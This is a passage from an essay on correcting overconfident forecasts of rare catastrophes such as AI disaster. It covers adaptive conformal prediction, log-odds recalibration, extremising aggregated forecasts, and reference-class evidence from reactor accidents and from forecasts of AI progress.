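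There is good evidence that adaptive ranges can stay near their target coverage when fixed ones do not. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, scaling each error by the volatility they had forecast. For four of the stocks, ranges with a fixed α (the miss rate used to set the range) clearly failed for long stretches. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the coverage of the adaptive ranges varied around 90% by about as much as chance would produce. With unscaled errors, it varied much more.

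Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, simulated a series in which each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus a random shock. Ranges with a fixed α contained only 72.6% of 500 outcomes, and the misses came in long runs. With step sizes of 0.01 and 0.05, the adaptive ranges contained 90% and 92%. This was a single simulated series, but it shows the kind of problem the rule fixes well.

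When the rule isn't needed, it widens ranges only slightly. For exchangeable, normally distributed errors and a 1% target, Zaffran and colleagues calculate that a step size of 0.05 makes the average range 3.4% wider. On harder data, the rule can produce infinite ranges too often. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) reports this problem in forecasts of Amazon's and Google's share prices. Several later versions of the rule choose the step size automatically. Zaffran and colleagues, for example, run many step sizes side by side and combine the results according to how well each has done.

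Some instability is unavoidable in any version of the rule. A forecaster with perfect 90% ranges would expect 100 misses in 1,000 independent cases, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The adaptive rule with a step size of 0.05 never allows more than 103. To stay within that limit, it must widen the ranges after bad luck and narrow them after good luck, even though nothing about the next case has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this problem. A rule with a looser guarantee, which lets the count stray by about the square root of the number of forecasts, as luck does, can do about as well as split conformal prediction on exchangeable data.

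### One outcome at most

Gibbs and Candès designed their rule for forecasters who learn each outcome before they make the next forecast, which someone forecasting a catastrophe can't do.

Suppose a forecaster states a 99% range every year for the number of deaths that AI systems will cause, and updates it with a step size of 0.005. Each year without a miss raises her working miss rate by 0.00005. Thirty such years would raise it from 1% to 1.15%, so her ranges would become slightly narrower. A catastrophe the next year would lower the rate to about 0.66%, but her range would widen only after the catastrophe. The guarantee doesn't help on this timescale, because it needs 19,900 annual forecasts to ensure that her share of misses is within one percentage point of the target.

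She can learn little from years without a miss in any case. If her ranges had a 1% chance of missing each year, she would have a 74% chance of going thirty years without a miss. If the yearly chance were 3%, she would still have a 40% chance of doing so. More frequent forecasts don't help if they all concern the same event. A forecaster who each month revises her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 will have made nearly 900 forecasts by then, but she will have only one outcome to check them against.

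A long-run average also lets later hits offset an early miss, but they can't make up for a catastrophe. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a stricter rule under which the share of misses may never exceed the target at any point. One example is a workshop that can make only one correction for every ten parts it has inspected so far. With a 10% target, the first nine ranges must include every possible outcome, because a single miss would exceed the target, and with a target of one in a thousand, the same is true of the first 999. A forecaster who can't tolerate even one early miss therefore gets no information from this rule during the period she cares about.

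The only possible substitutes are outcomes that arrive more often, such as near misses or the results of intermediate forecasts about AI progress. The forecaster could define "serious" in advance, state ranges for the number of serious AI incidents each quarter, and widen them whenever she missed. The long-run guarantee would then apply to her incident forecasts. But a catastrophe would be larger than any incident in her record, so to estimate its chance she would still have to assume a shape for the tail. Near misses also prompt people to repair whatever went wrong, so later incidents come from somewhat different systems. The adaptive rule can follow such changes in the number of incidents, but the repairs might prevent many small failures without changing the risk of a very large one.

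## Correcting a small probability on the log-odds scale

Someone forecasting a catastrophe can't wait to build up a record of her own errors, but she can correct her estimate using records of other people's. These records mostly concern quantities such as masses, costs and energy use, while her estimate is a probability, say 0.1%.

Stretching a range of probabilities directly can push its ends outside 0 to 100%, as it did for the engineer's bridge. Stretching it on the log-odds scale keeps both ends within those limits. An ordinary logarithmic scale keeps the lower end above 0% but can push the upper end past 100%. It was good enough for the tiny risks in Shlyakhter's benzene example, but a range from 0.01% to 1% reaches a factor of ten either side of 0.1%, so making it four times as wide on that scale takes the upper end to 1,000%.

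Two corrections use the log-odds scale. One moves a single probability, and the other widens a range around a probability and then averages over that range. They need different evidence and can give very different answers.

### Multiplying the log-odds

The first correction multiplies the log-odds of a stated probability by a recalibration slope, b:

log-odds of corrected probability = b × log-odds of stated probability

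Multiplying the log-odds by a slope b raises the odds to the power b, so b = 0.5 takes their square root. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, which become 1 to 31.6, or 3.1%. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.4 to 1, or 81%. A slope below 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a slope above 1 moves it away.

The analyst takes a record of stated probabilities and their outcomes, and picks the slope that would have made those outcomes most likely. This method is called Platt scaling. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes an AI forecasting system, adds a constant that shifts all the log-odds up or down, and tries a further shift for each of nine sources of questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits the same kind of line to people's judgements of whether a blood cell is a blast (an immature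 cell).

A straight line assumes that one slope holds everywhere, so a line fitted to forecasts between 20% and 80% gives a correction for 0.1% even if the record has no evidence about forecasts that low. Getting direct evidence wouldn't need an enormous record. Among 100 independent events that forecasters put at 0.1%, the chance that none happened would be about 90% if the forecasts were right, but only about 4% if each event's real chance were 3.1%.

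Applying a slope of b = 0.5 to both ends of a range narrows it on the log-odds scale. A range from 0.01% to 1% becomes roughly 1% to 9%, so the ends go from a factor of 100 apart to a factor of 9 apart. A forecaster who made this correction to admit that she knew less than she had claimed would end up with a higher estimate and a narrower range.

### Widening the range and averaging over it

The second correction keeps the central estimate and moves the ends of the range around it. Suppose the forecaster's 0.1% comes with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. As before, we have to use a much better informed estimate in place of the true probability.

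In log-odds the estimate is −6.91 and each end is about 2.31 away. Doubling the width moves the ends to −11.52 and −2.29, which convert back to 0.001% and 9%. Quadrupling it gives a range from 0.00001% to 91%. (Factors of about 2 and 4 are what Shlyakhter's tables give for physical measurements and for population forecasts.)

Averaging the probabilities in the distribution, weighted by how likely each one is, reduces such a range to a single probability. If the log-odds follow a normal curve, their standard deviation before any widening is 2.31/1.645, or 1.40. The average has no simple formula, so the figures below come from numerical integration. The last column instead uses a Student-t curve with ν = 2 and the same 90% range.

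| Width | 90% range | Median | Mean, normal curve | Mean, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| Doubled | 0.001% to 9% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Quadrupled | 0.00001% to 91% | 0.1% | 12% | 9% |

The median stays at 0.1% because the widening stretches both halves of the curve equally, so half of the distribution remains on each side. The mean rises because the lower half can't stretch below zero, while the upper half can stretch towards 100%, about a thousand times the median. In a simpler case, if the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%. Widening the pair to 10% and 0.001% raises the average to about 5%, although both pairs are centred on about 0.1% on the log-odds scale.

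Replacing the normal curve with a Student-t curve raises the mean on the stated range but lowers it on the quadrupled range. On the stated range, the heavier tail nearly quadruples the mean, because it gives a 0.6% chance that the true probability is above 50%, which the normal curve makes almost impossible. On the quadrupled range, the normal curve already puts 11% of its weight above 50%, while the Student-t curve, which has more of its weight near the centre, puts only 8% there. The Student-t curve's extreme tail can't make up the difference, because no probability exceeds 100%.

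A single decision depends on the mean probability, not the median. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you draw from an urn in which 1% of the balls are black or one in which 0.01% are. Your chance of drawing a black ball is 0.505%, the mean of the two, and that is the figure to use in deciding what to pay for insurance against drawing one. The same holds for a catastrophe that can happen only once, as long as the loss is the same whichever probability is correct.

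The average risk is not enough to calculate the chance over repeated draws. If we draw one ball each year for a century from the same unknown urn, the chance of at least one black ball is 32%. Treating each year as a separate 0.505% risk gives 40%, which is too high because a long run without a black ball is evidence that the urn is the safer one.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster's 0.1% is a median. If she had already averaged over her doubts, 0.1% is her mean, and her stated range is inconsistent with it, or at least isn't centred on it in log-odds. Doubling the range's width while holding the mean at 0.1% would lower the median to about 0.0024% but leave the probability relevant to the decision unchanged. Forecasters rarely say whether they are giving a median or a mean, so applying the correction without asking may count their uncertainty twice.

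Even if she did mean a median, the top twentieth of the distribution contributes about 70% of the 2%. In that part, the true probability is above 9% and averages 27%. So doubling the width amounts to claiming a one in twenty chance that the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 90. That may be reasonable for a guess about a new technology, but it would be absurd for the chance of being dealt a particular poker hand, and we can't learn which kind of estimate we have from a record of physical constants.

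### Choosing the anchor

If the range grows without limit, its mean approaches 50%, with half the distribution near 0 and half near 1. Multiplying log-odds by a slope below 1 pulls towards 50% too. There is nothing special about 50% except that its log-odds are zero, so a more general rule lets the analyst choose the anchor, p₀:

log-odds of corrected probability = b × log-odds of p + (1 − b) × log-odds of p₀

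*Probabilistic Inference*, a study of how people combine probabilities, takes this formula from Zhang and Maloney, who used it to describe distorted judgements. A probability equal to the anchor does not change. All others move towards the anchor if b is below 1 and away from it if b is above 1.

A short derivation shows what the anchor stands for. Suppose that the true log-odds of events of some kind follow a normal curve with mean m and variance V, and that a forecaster's log-odds are the true ones plus a random error with variance E. Bayes' rule then gives a best estimate that lies between hers and m, with

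b = V/(V + E)

on her estimate and the remaining weight on m. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use a version with m = 0 to explain why forecasters who know that they lack information move their own answers towards 50%. In general, m is the log-odds of the anchor. It should be a typical value for events like the one in question, and 50% is typical of very few kinds of catastrophe.

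The derivation also connects the two corrections. The analyst is still uncertain after combining her estimate with the anchor, with a variance of b × E, and should average over this remaining uncertainty too. Widening a range while keeping its median is equivalent to letting V go to infinity, so that b = 1. This assumes that before hearing the estimate we had no idea whether the event was nearly certain or had a one-in-a-trillion chance.

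The table shows how much this affects the 0.1% estimate. It uses b = 0.5, which follows if the doubled range correctly measures the forecaster's errors and true log-odds vary just as widely around the anchor.

| Anchor | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.32% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 0.02% |

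The highest mean is more than 400 times the lowest. With an anchor of one in a million, treating the forecaster as unreliable lowers the estimate from 0.1% to 0.02%, because the anchor gets more weight when she knows less. So her overconfidence doesn't by itself imply that the risk is higher than she thinks. Someone has to justify an anchor first, and for an event without precedent that may be nearly as hard as answering the original question.

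We can't get the anchor from the question itself either. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" has two answers, which suggests 50%, but the same future could be divided into ten outcomes of which catastrophe is one, which suggests 10%. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that such divisions affect the probabilities people state, which are biased towards equal shares for all the listed events. They call this partition dependence. Their explanation is that people typically start from an "ignorance prior", with the same probability for each listed event, and then adjust too little for what they know.

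A small amount of this bias can greatly distort a small probability. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a weighted sum of the support for an event and a prior belief about the listed events. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 0.1%, but she gives 1% of the weight to a prior that divides probability equally among the listed events. She will say 0.6% if two events are listed, 0.2% if there are ten, and 0.11% if there are a hundred.

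If she has been pulled towards 50% in this way, a correction that pulls her further towards it makes the error worse, and the right slope would be above 1. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* likewise notes that people often overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. It is hard to say how strong the bias is in a given case. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported partition dependence but found it more sensitive to context than expected. A forecaster who has spent months on a question presumably relies less on equal shares than someone answering a questionnaire, but none of these studies establishes how much less.

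### Averaged forecasts often need a slope above 1

The evidence for slopes above 1 is better when the forecast is an average over many people. Baron and colleagues used 1,973 people's forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They averaged the forecasts for each of 80 questions with two possible answers, then looked for the slope that gave the best Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

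| Forecasters | How combined | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Statisticians call this extremising. Baron and colleagues give two reasons why it helps. The first is that random error pushes the mean towards 50%, because someone who ought to say 99% can err much further downwards than upwards. This hardly affects the median, so it can't explain why the median needs correcting too. The second is that each forecaster keeps her estimate closer to 50% because she knows she is missing information, while the group as a whole is missing less.

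*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of the second reason. A coin has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, and two experts forecast tomorrow's toss. If both have seen the same earlier toss come up heads, each should give heads a 2/3 chance, and the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If each has seen a different toss come up heads, each should still say 2/3, but the combined forecast should be 3/4. The experts' forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can get both right.

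The best slope therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that making an average less extreme is sometimes right, and Baron and colleagues found later cases in which the best slope was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. But slopes above 1 have a good record on geopolitical questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a one-parameter method on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

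Extremising, like shrinking, needs an anchor. If the average forecast is 40% and the slope is 1.73, pushing the forecast away from 50% lowers it to 33%, while pushing it away from 36% raises it to 43%. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared these two anchors on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where 36% was the share that had resolved "yes". The Brier score was 0.116 for the plain average of the log-odds, 0.111 with the 50% anchor and 0.106 with the 36% anchor. He notes that the comparison is a little unfair, because he took the 36% from the outcomes of the same questions. In the comments, Alex Mennen suggests using the forecasts of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject as the anchor, and pushing the experts' forecasts away from those.

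Sevilla's slope of about 1.73, the square root of 3, comes from a theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. It is the safest choice in the worst case, provided that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, applied the same slope to an AI system's forecasts and lowered its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A slope fitted to a different set of questions lowered it only to 0.1104. But a slope that works on one record doesn't reliably work on another. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied 1.73 to another set of AI forecasts, the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

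A slope of 1.73 changes 0.1% to 0.0006%, or about one in 157,000. The slope of 0.5 gave 3.1%, nearly 5,000 times as much. The corrected figure therefore depends heavily on whether a published estimate of AI catastrophe is one person's judgement or the average of a panel's.

I would trust neither figure very far, and the evidence for the lower one is weak for a specific reason.

 

In Alur and colleagues' data, extremising helped most with forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Changing a very small forecast barely affects the Brier score. If an event doesn't happen, lowering its forecast from 0.1% to 0.0006% improves the score by about 0.000001. A slope chosen to minimise the Brier score is therefore fitted mainly to middling probabilities.

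### A separate term for a flawed argument

A different approach leaves the estimate alone and asks how likely it is that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall chance is

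P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its figure more precise would barely change the total.

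This averages over possibilities, like the mean of a widened range, but uses two cases instead of a continuous curve. It gives quite different results from a recalibration slope, as the table shows for the same pair of one-in-a-thousand figures.

| Stated probability | Log-odds halved | With a term for a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 9.99% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 0.003% | 0.0001% |

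The extra term sets a floor, which matters only for estimates near or below it. Raising 0.1% to 2%, as doubling the range did, would require roughly a 10% chance of a flaw and a 19% chance of catastrophe given the flaw. Those are strong claims, but a critic can see each one and dispute it separately.

As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. To find where an argument might fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into its background theory, the model built from the theory, and the calculations. The model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers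 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance of a disaster involving "strange matter" at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it.

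The discovery supports Ord and colleagues' point about hidden flaws, but it is weaker evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the gap, their bound fell to less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and the second term is large only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely when the argument fails.

Ord and colleagues work backwards from the formula to what someone would have to believe to find the Large Hadron Collider's risk acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the second term, which is the chance of a flaw times the chance of disaster given a flaw, has to stay below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument,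 though they admit that we have very little idea what the figure is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their reasoning to the courts, and reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number as an overall probability, whatever the physics.

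One objection is that doubt could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but reply that when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, practically any other figure is higher. This reply is convincing for one in a billion but much weaker for 0.1%, since plenty of imagined catastrophes have a true probability well below that. They also consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it harmless. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

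Doubts about the method change the estimate less than one might expect. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, averaging that with their one in a million still gives about one in ten million. But any large probability someone proposes would raise the average in the same way, even a bad one. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Reflective Altruism, a blog critical of such reasoning, objects to arguments that give an implausible claim a non-trivial probability without offering substantial new evidence for it. The objection applies to the chance of disaster given a flaw whenever somebody makes that number up. It also applies to the top of a widened range, because the 27% average behind the corrected figure of 2% came from the shape of a curve and not from anything known about the catastrophe.

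Evidence can shrink the second term as well as support it. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions reduces the chance that both are wrong. The collider's later safety analysis added such arguments about black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. It also argued that any dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A multiplier taken from past errors would be the same before and after the analysis.

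## Choosing an error record for a risk without precedent

Correcting a forecast of AI catastrophe requires an error record from another subject. The factor for widening a 95% range varies by subject, from 1.3 for stable particles to 4.6 for tests between laboratories.

The choice of error record can change an estimate a lot. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The term here meant AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, assuming that it happens before 2100. Those dates are 24 and 13 years from 2026. Doubling the distance between them on a logarithmic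 scale, as the record of nuclear physics suggests, moves the 25% date to 2033. Quadrupling it, as the record of population projections suggests, moves that date to 2028.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of errors differs between them. The engineer's new bridge can be classed with all bridges, with her firm's bridges and perhaps with bridges of untried design, each with its own history of cost overruns. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases. The narrowest class for an AI catastrophe is empty, and every wider class leaves out something that might matter. Shlyakhter admits that analysts usually have only partly relevant records to choose from.

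| Record | What people estimated | Who set the range or probability | Time ahead | Correction implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | A fixed quantity | The experimenters | None | 95% ranges 1.9 to 3.7 times as wide |
| UN population projections | A country's population | One agency | 12 years | 95% ranges 4.1 times as wide |
| US energy projections | Production and use by sector | One agency | 3 to 7 years | 95% ranges about 4.5 times as wide |
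| Reactor accidents | Yearly chance of a core melt | Engineers with a model | Decades of operation | Probability 4 to 7 times as high |
| Cooke's expert panels | Quantities in the experts' own fields | Individual experts | Usually short | Differs by person |
| Geopolitical tournaments | Whether an event will happen | Thousands of volunteers | Mostly under a year | Slope of about 0.87 |
| AI progress | Test scores, revenue, dates | Experts and practised forecasters | 1 to 3 years | Mostly an upward shift |

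### Reactors, test questions and tournaments

Estimating the risk of a reactor accident resembles estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, because engineers had to put a small probability on a disaster in a complicated technology with very little experience of such disasters. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and severe core melts had occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times the calculated rate, or seven times if each of Fukushima's three melted cores is counted separately.

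Three accidents are a small sample, and there was about a 4% chance of three or more even if the calculated rate was right. The study also covered American designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was a very different Soviet one. American reactors have had one core melt since 1975, which had roughly a one in five chance at the calculated rate. Better evidence of overconfidence came in 1978, before any of these accidents, when a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study's error bounds were greatly understated, though it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

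The reactor record corrects a probability directly, but it doesn't show which rule to use. One rule multiplies the probability by four, which turns 0.1% into 0.4%. Another multiplies the log-odds by a recalibration slope, b. The log-odds of one in 20,000 are −9.9 and those of one in 4,800 are −8.5, so b = 0.86, which turns 0.1% into 0.27%. The two rules agree at one in 20,000, the only point where there is evidence, and differ everywhere else.

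The mathematician Roger Cooke takes the error record from the same panel of experts whose ranges need correcting. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point for about ten quantities in her own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts also give these points for the quantities that nobody can check yet. Cooke scores them on whether their hits and misses are plausible for a well-calibrated person and on how narrow their ranges are, and he gives better scorers more weight in the panel's answer. Most of the several hundred experts who have answered such questions failed the calibration test, which is consistent with other research.

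This method allows for differences between people, which a single factor for a whole field ignores. Its weakness is that it relies on few questions. With ten questions, a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain only 75% of true values has about a one in four chance of missing at most one, and so of looking well calibrated. The method also works only if her calibration on the test questions is a guide to her calibration on the real one. For AI catastrophe, the test questions would have to be about something like next year's AI models, and skill at those may not carry over.

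Geopolitical tournaments imply the smallest correction. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored one from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that tracking accuracy there identified methods and people that did much better than the baseline, and the best of these people became known as superforecasters. Across three years of the tournament, thousands of participants were overconfident by only about 3%, mostly in their most confident forecasts. If the events they called 90% likely happened 87% of the time, the slope is 0.87. Similarly, 90% ranges that contained the true value 87% of the time would need to be only 9% wider. But the participants forecast events a few months away, could revise their answers as news came in, and learned how they had scored.

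### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are closer in subject, and some of the people who make them also estimate the chance of catastrophe. The record starts in 2021, when the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, progress on benchmarks such as MATH landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The forecasts were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The two accounts differ on who did worse. In one, machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. In the other, experts underpredicted progress even more than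 the forecasters did.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament asked 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

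| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures don't count misses, but we can roughly convert them if each is the chance a group gave to a result at least that good. A 90% range leaves 5% at each end and an 80% range leaves 10%. On that reading, one of the four outcomes fell above the superforecasters' 90% range, three fell above their 80% range, and all four fell above their 50% range. For the domain experts, none fell above the 90% range, one fell above the 80% range and two fell above the 50% range, with a third exactly on its edge. (The figures summarise many people's answers, so no single person necessarily held these ranges.)

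All four outcomes were above the centre of the superforecasters' distributions, so widening their ranges is a poor correction. If those distributions are treated as normal, the outcomes were 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 stated standard deviations too high. The root-mean-square error is about 1.5, so a rule that keeps the centre fixed would make the ranges about 50% wider. But if the superforecasters had raised all four forecasts by the average error of 1.4 standard deviations, the remaining errors would have been only about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the original ranges would have been wider than necessary. For the domain experts, the root-mean-square error is about 0.9, so this record gives no reason to widen their ranges.

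Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about green technology, so their record is a reason not to shift all forecasts of new technology upwards. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

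The institute's newer record comes from a panel of 339 experts who forecast AI's progress and effects every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but early results have again been higher than forecast. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from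 12% to 62%, so although the score exceeded the median forecast, it is less clear that the experts underestimated the ability behind it.

In the spring 2026 survey, panelists also forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

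Errors in median forecasts don't show how often outcomes fell outside people's ranges. One panelist, Todd (2026), reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that three of his five forecasts were within his interval and that the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. For example, he expected AI to reach 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September. The count is hard to interpret without a stated confidence level, because three hits in five is about right for 50% ranges but poor for 90% ranges. Some of the three hits could also become misses, because they concern the end of 2026 or later.

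Other groups did better, or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better than people.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
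| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median, two of them barely, and two were below. A smaller group of 15 forecasters was much too high on FrontierMath. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, their middle-half range for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 52% to 78.5% in early 2025, and the outcome fell below it. A single miss is no surprise for a 50% range, but this one was in the opposite direction from the tournament's.

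The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very fast AI takeoff, also overestimated the pace of progress in most respects. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised this to about 75%. But Todd points out that the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

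The direction of the errors therefore depends on who was forecasting. Superforecasters and the general public were mostly too slow, people already expecting rapid change were roughly right on benchmarks, and the writers of the fastest scenario were too fast. A correction based on one group's errors could make another group's forecasts worse.

The right widening factor also depends on whether the range is one expert's or the whole panel's. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. If "variation" means variance, a range that includes both is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical individual's. Applying a factor derived from individuals' errors to the panel's combined range would therefore count some uncertainty twice.

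None of this tests forecasts over decades. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power of AI systems with that of brains to estimate when AI would match human abilities, and her central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges her premises largely correct and her conclusion about twenty years too late. Such AI has not arrived, so the post can only compare her date with current opinion, not with an outcome. The median estimate from experts the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 was still 2050.

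### Does overconfidence carry over?

Borrowing a factor from another field assumes that overconfidence is a trait of human judgement and that its size is similar across fields. If both assumptions are true, people who forecast AI catastrophe are probably overconfident too, and to about the same degree.

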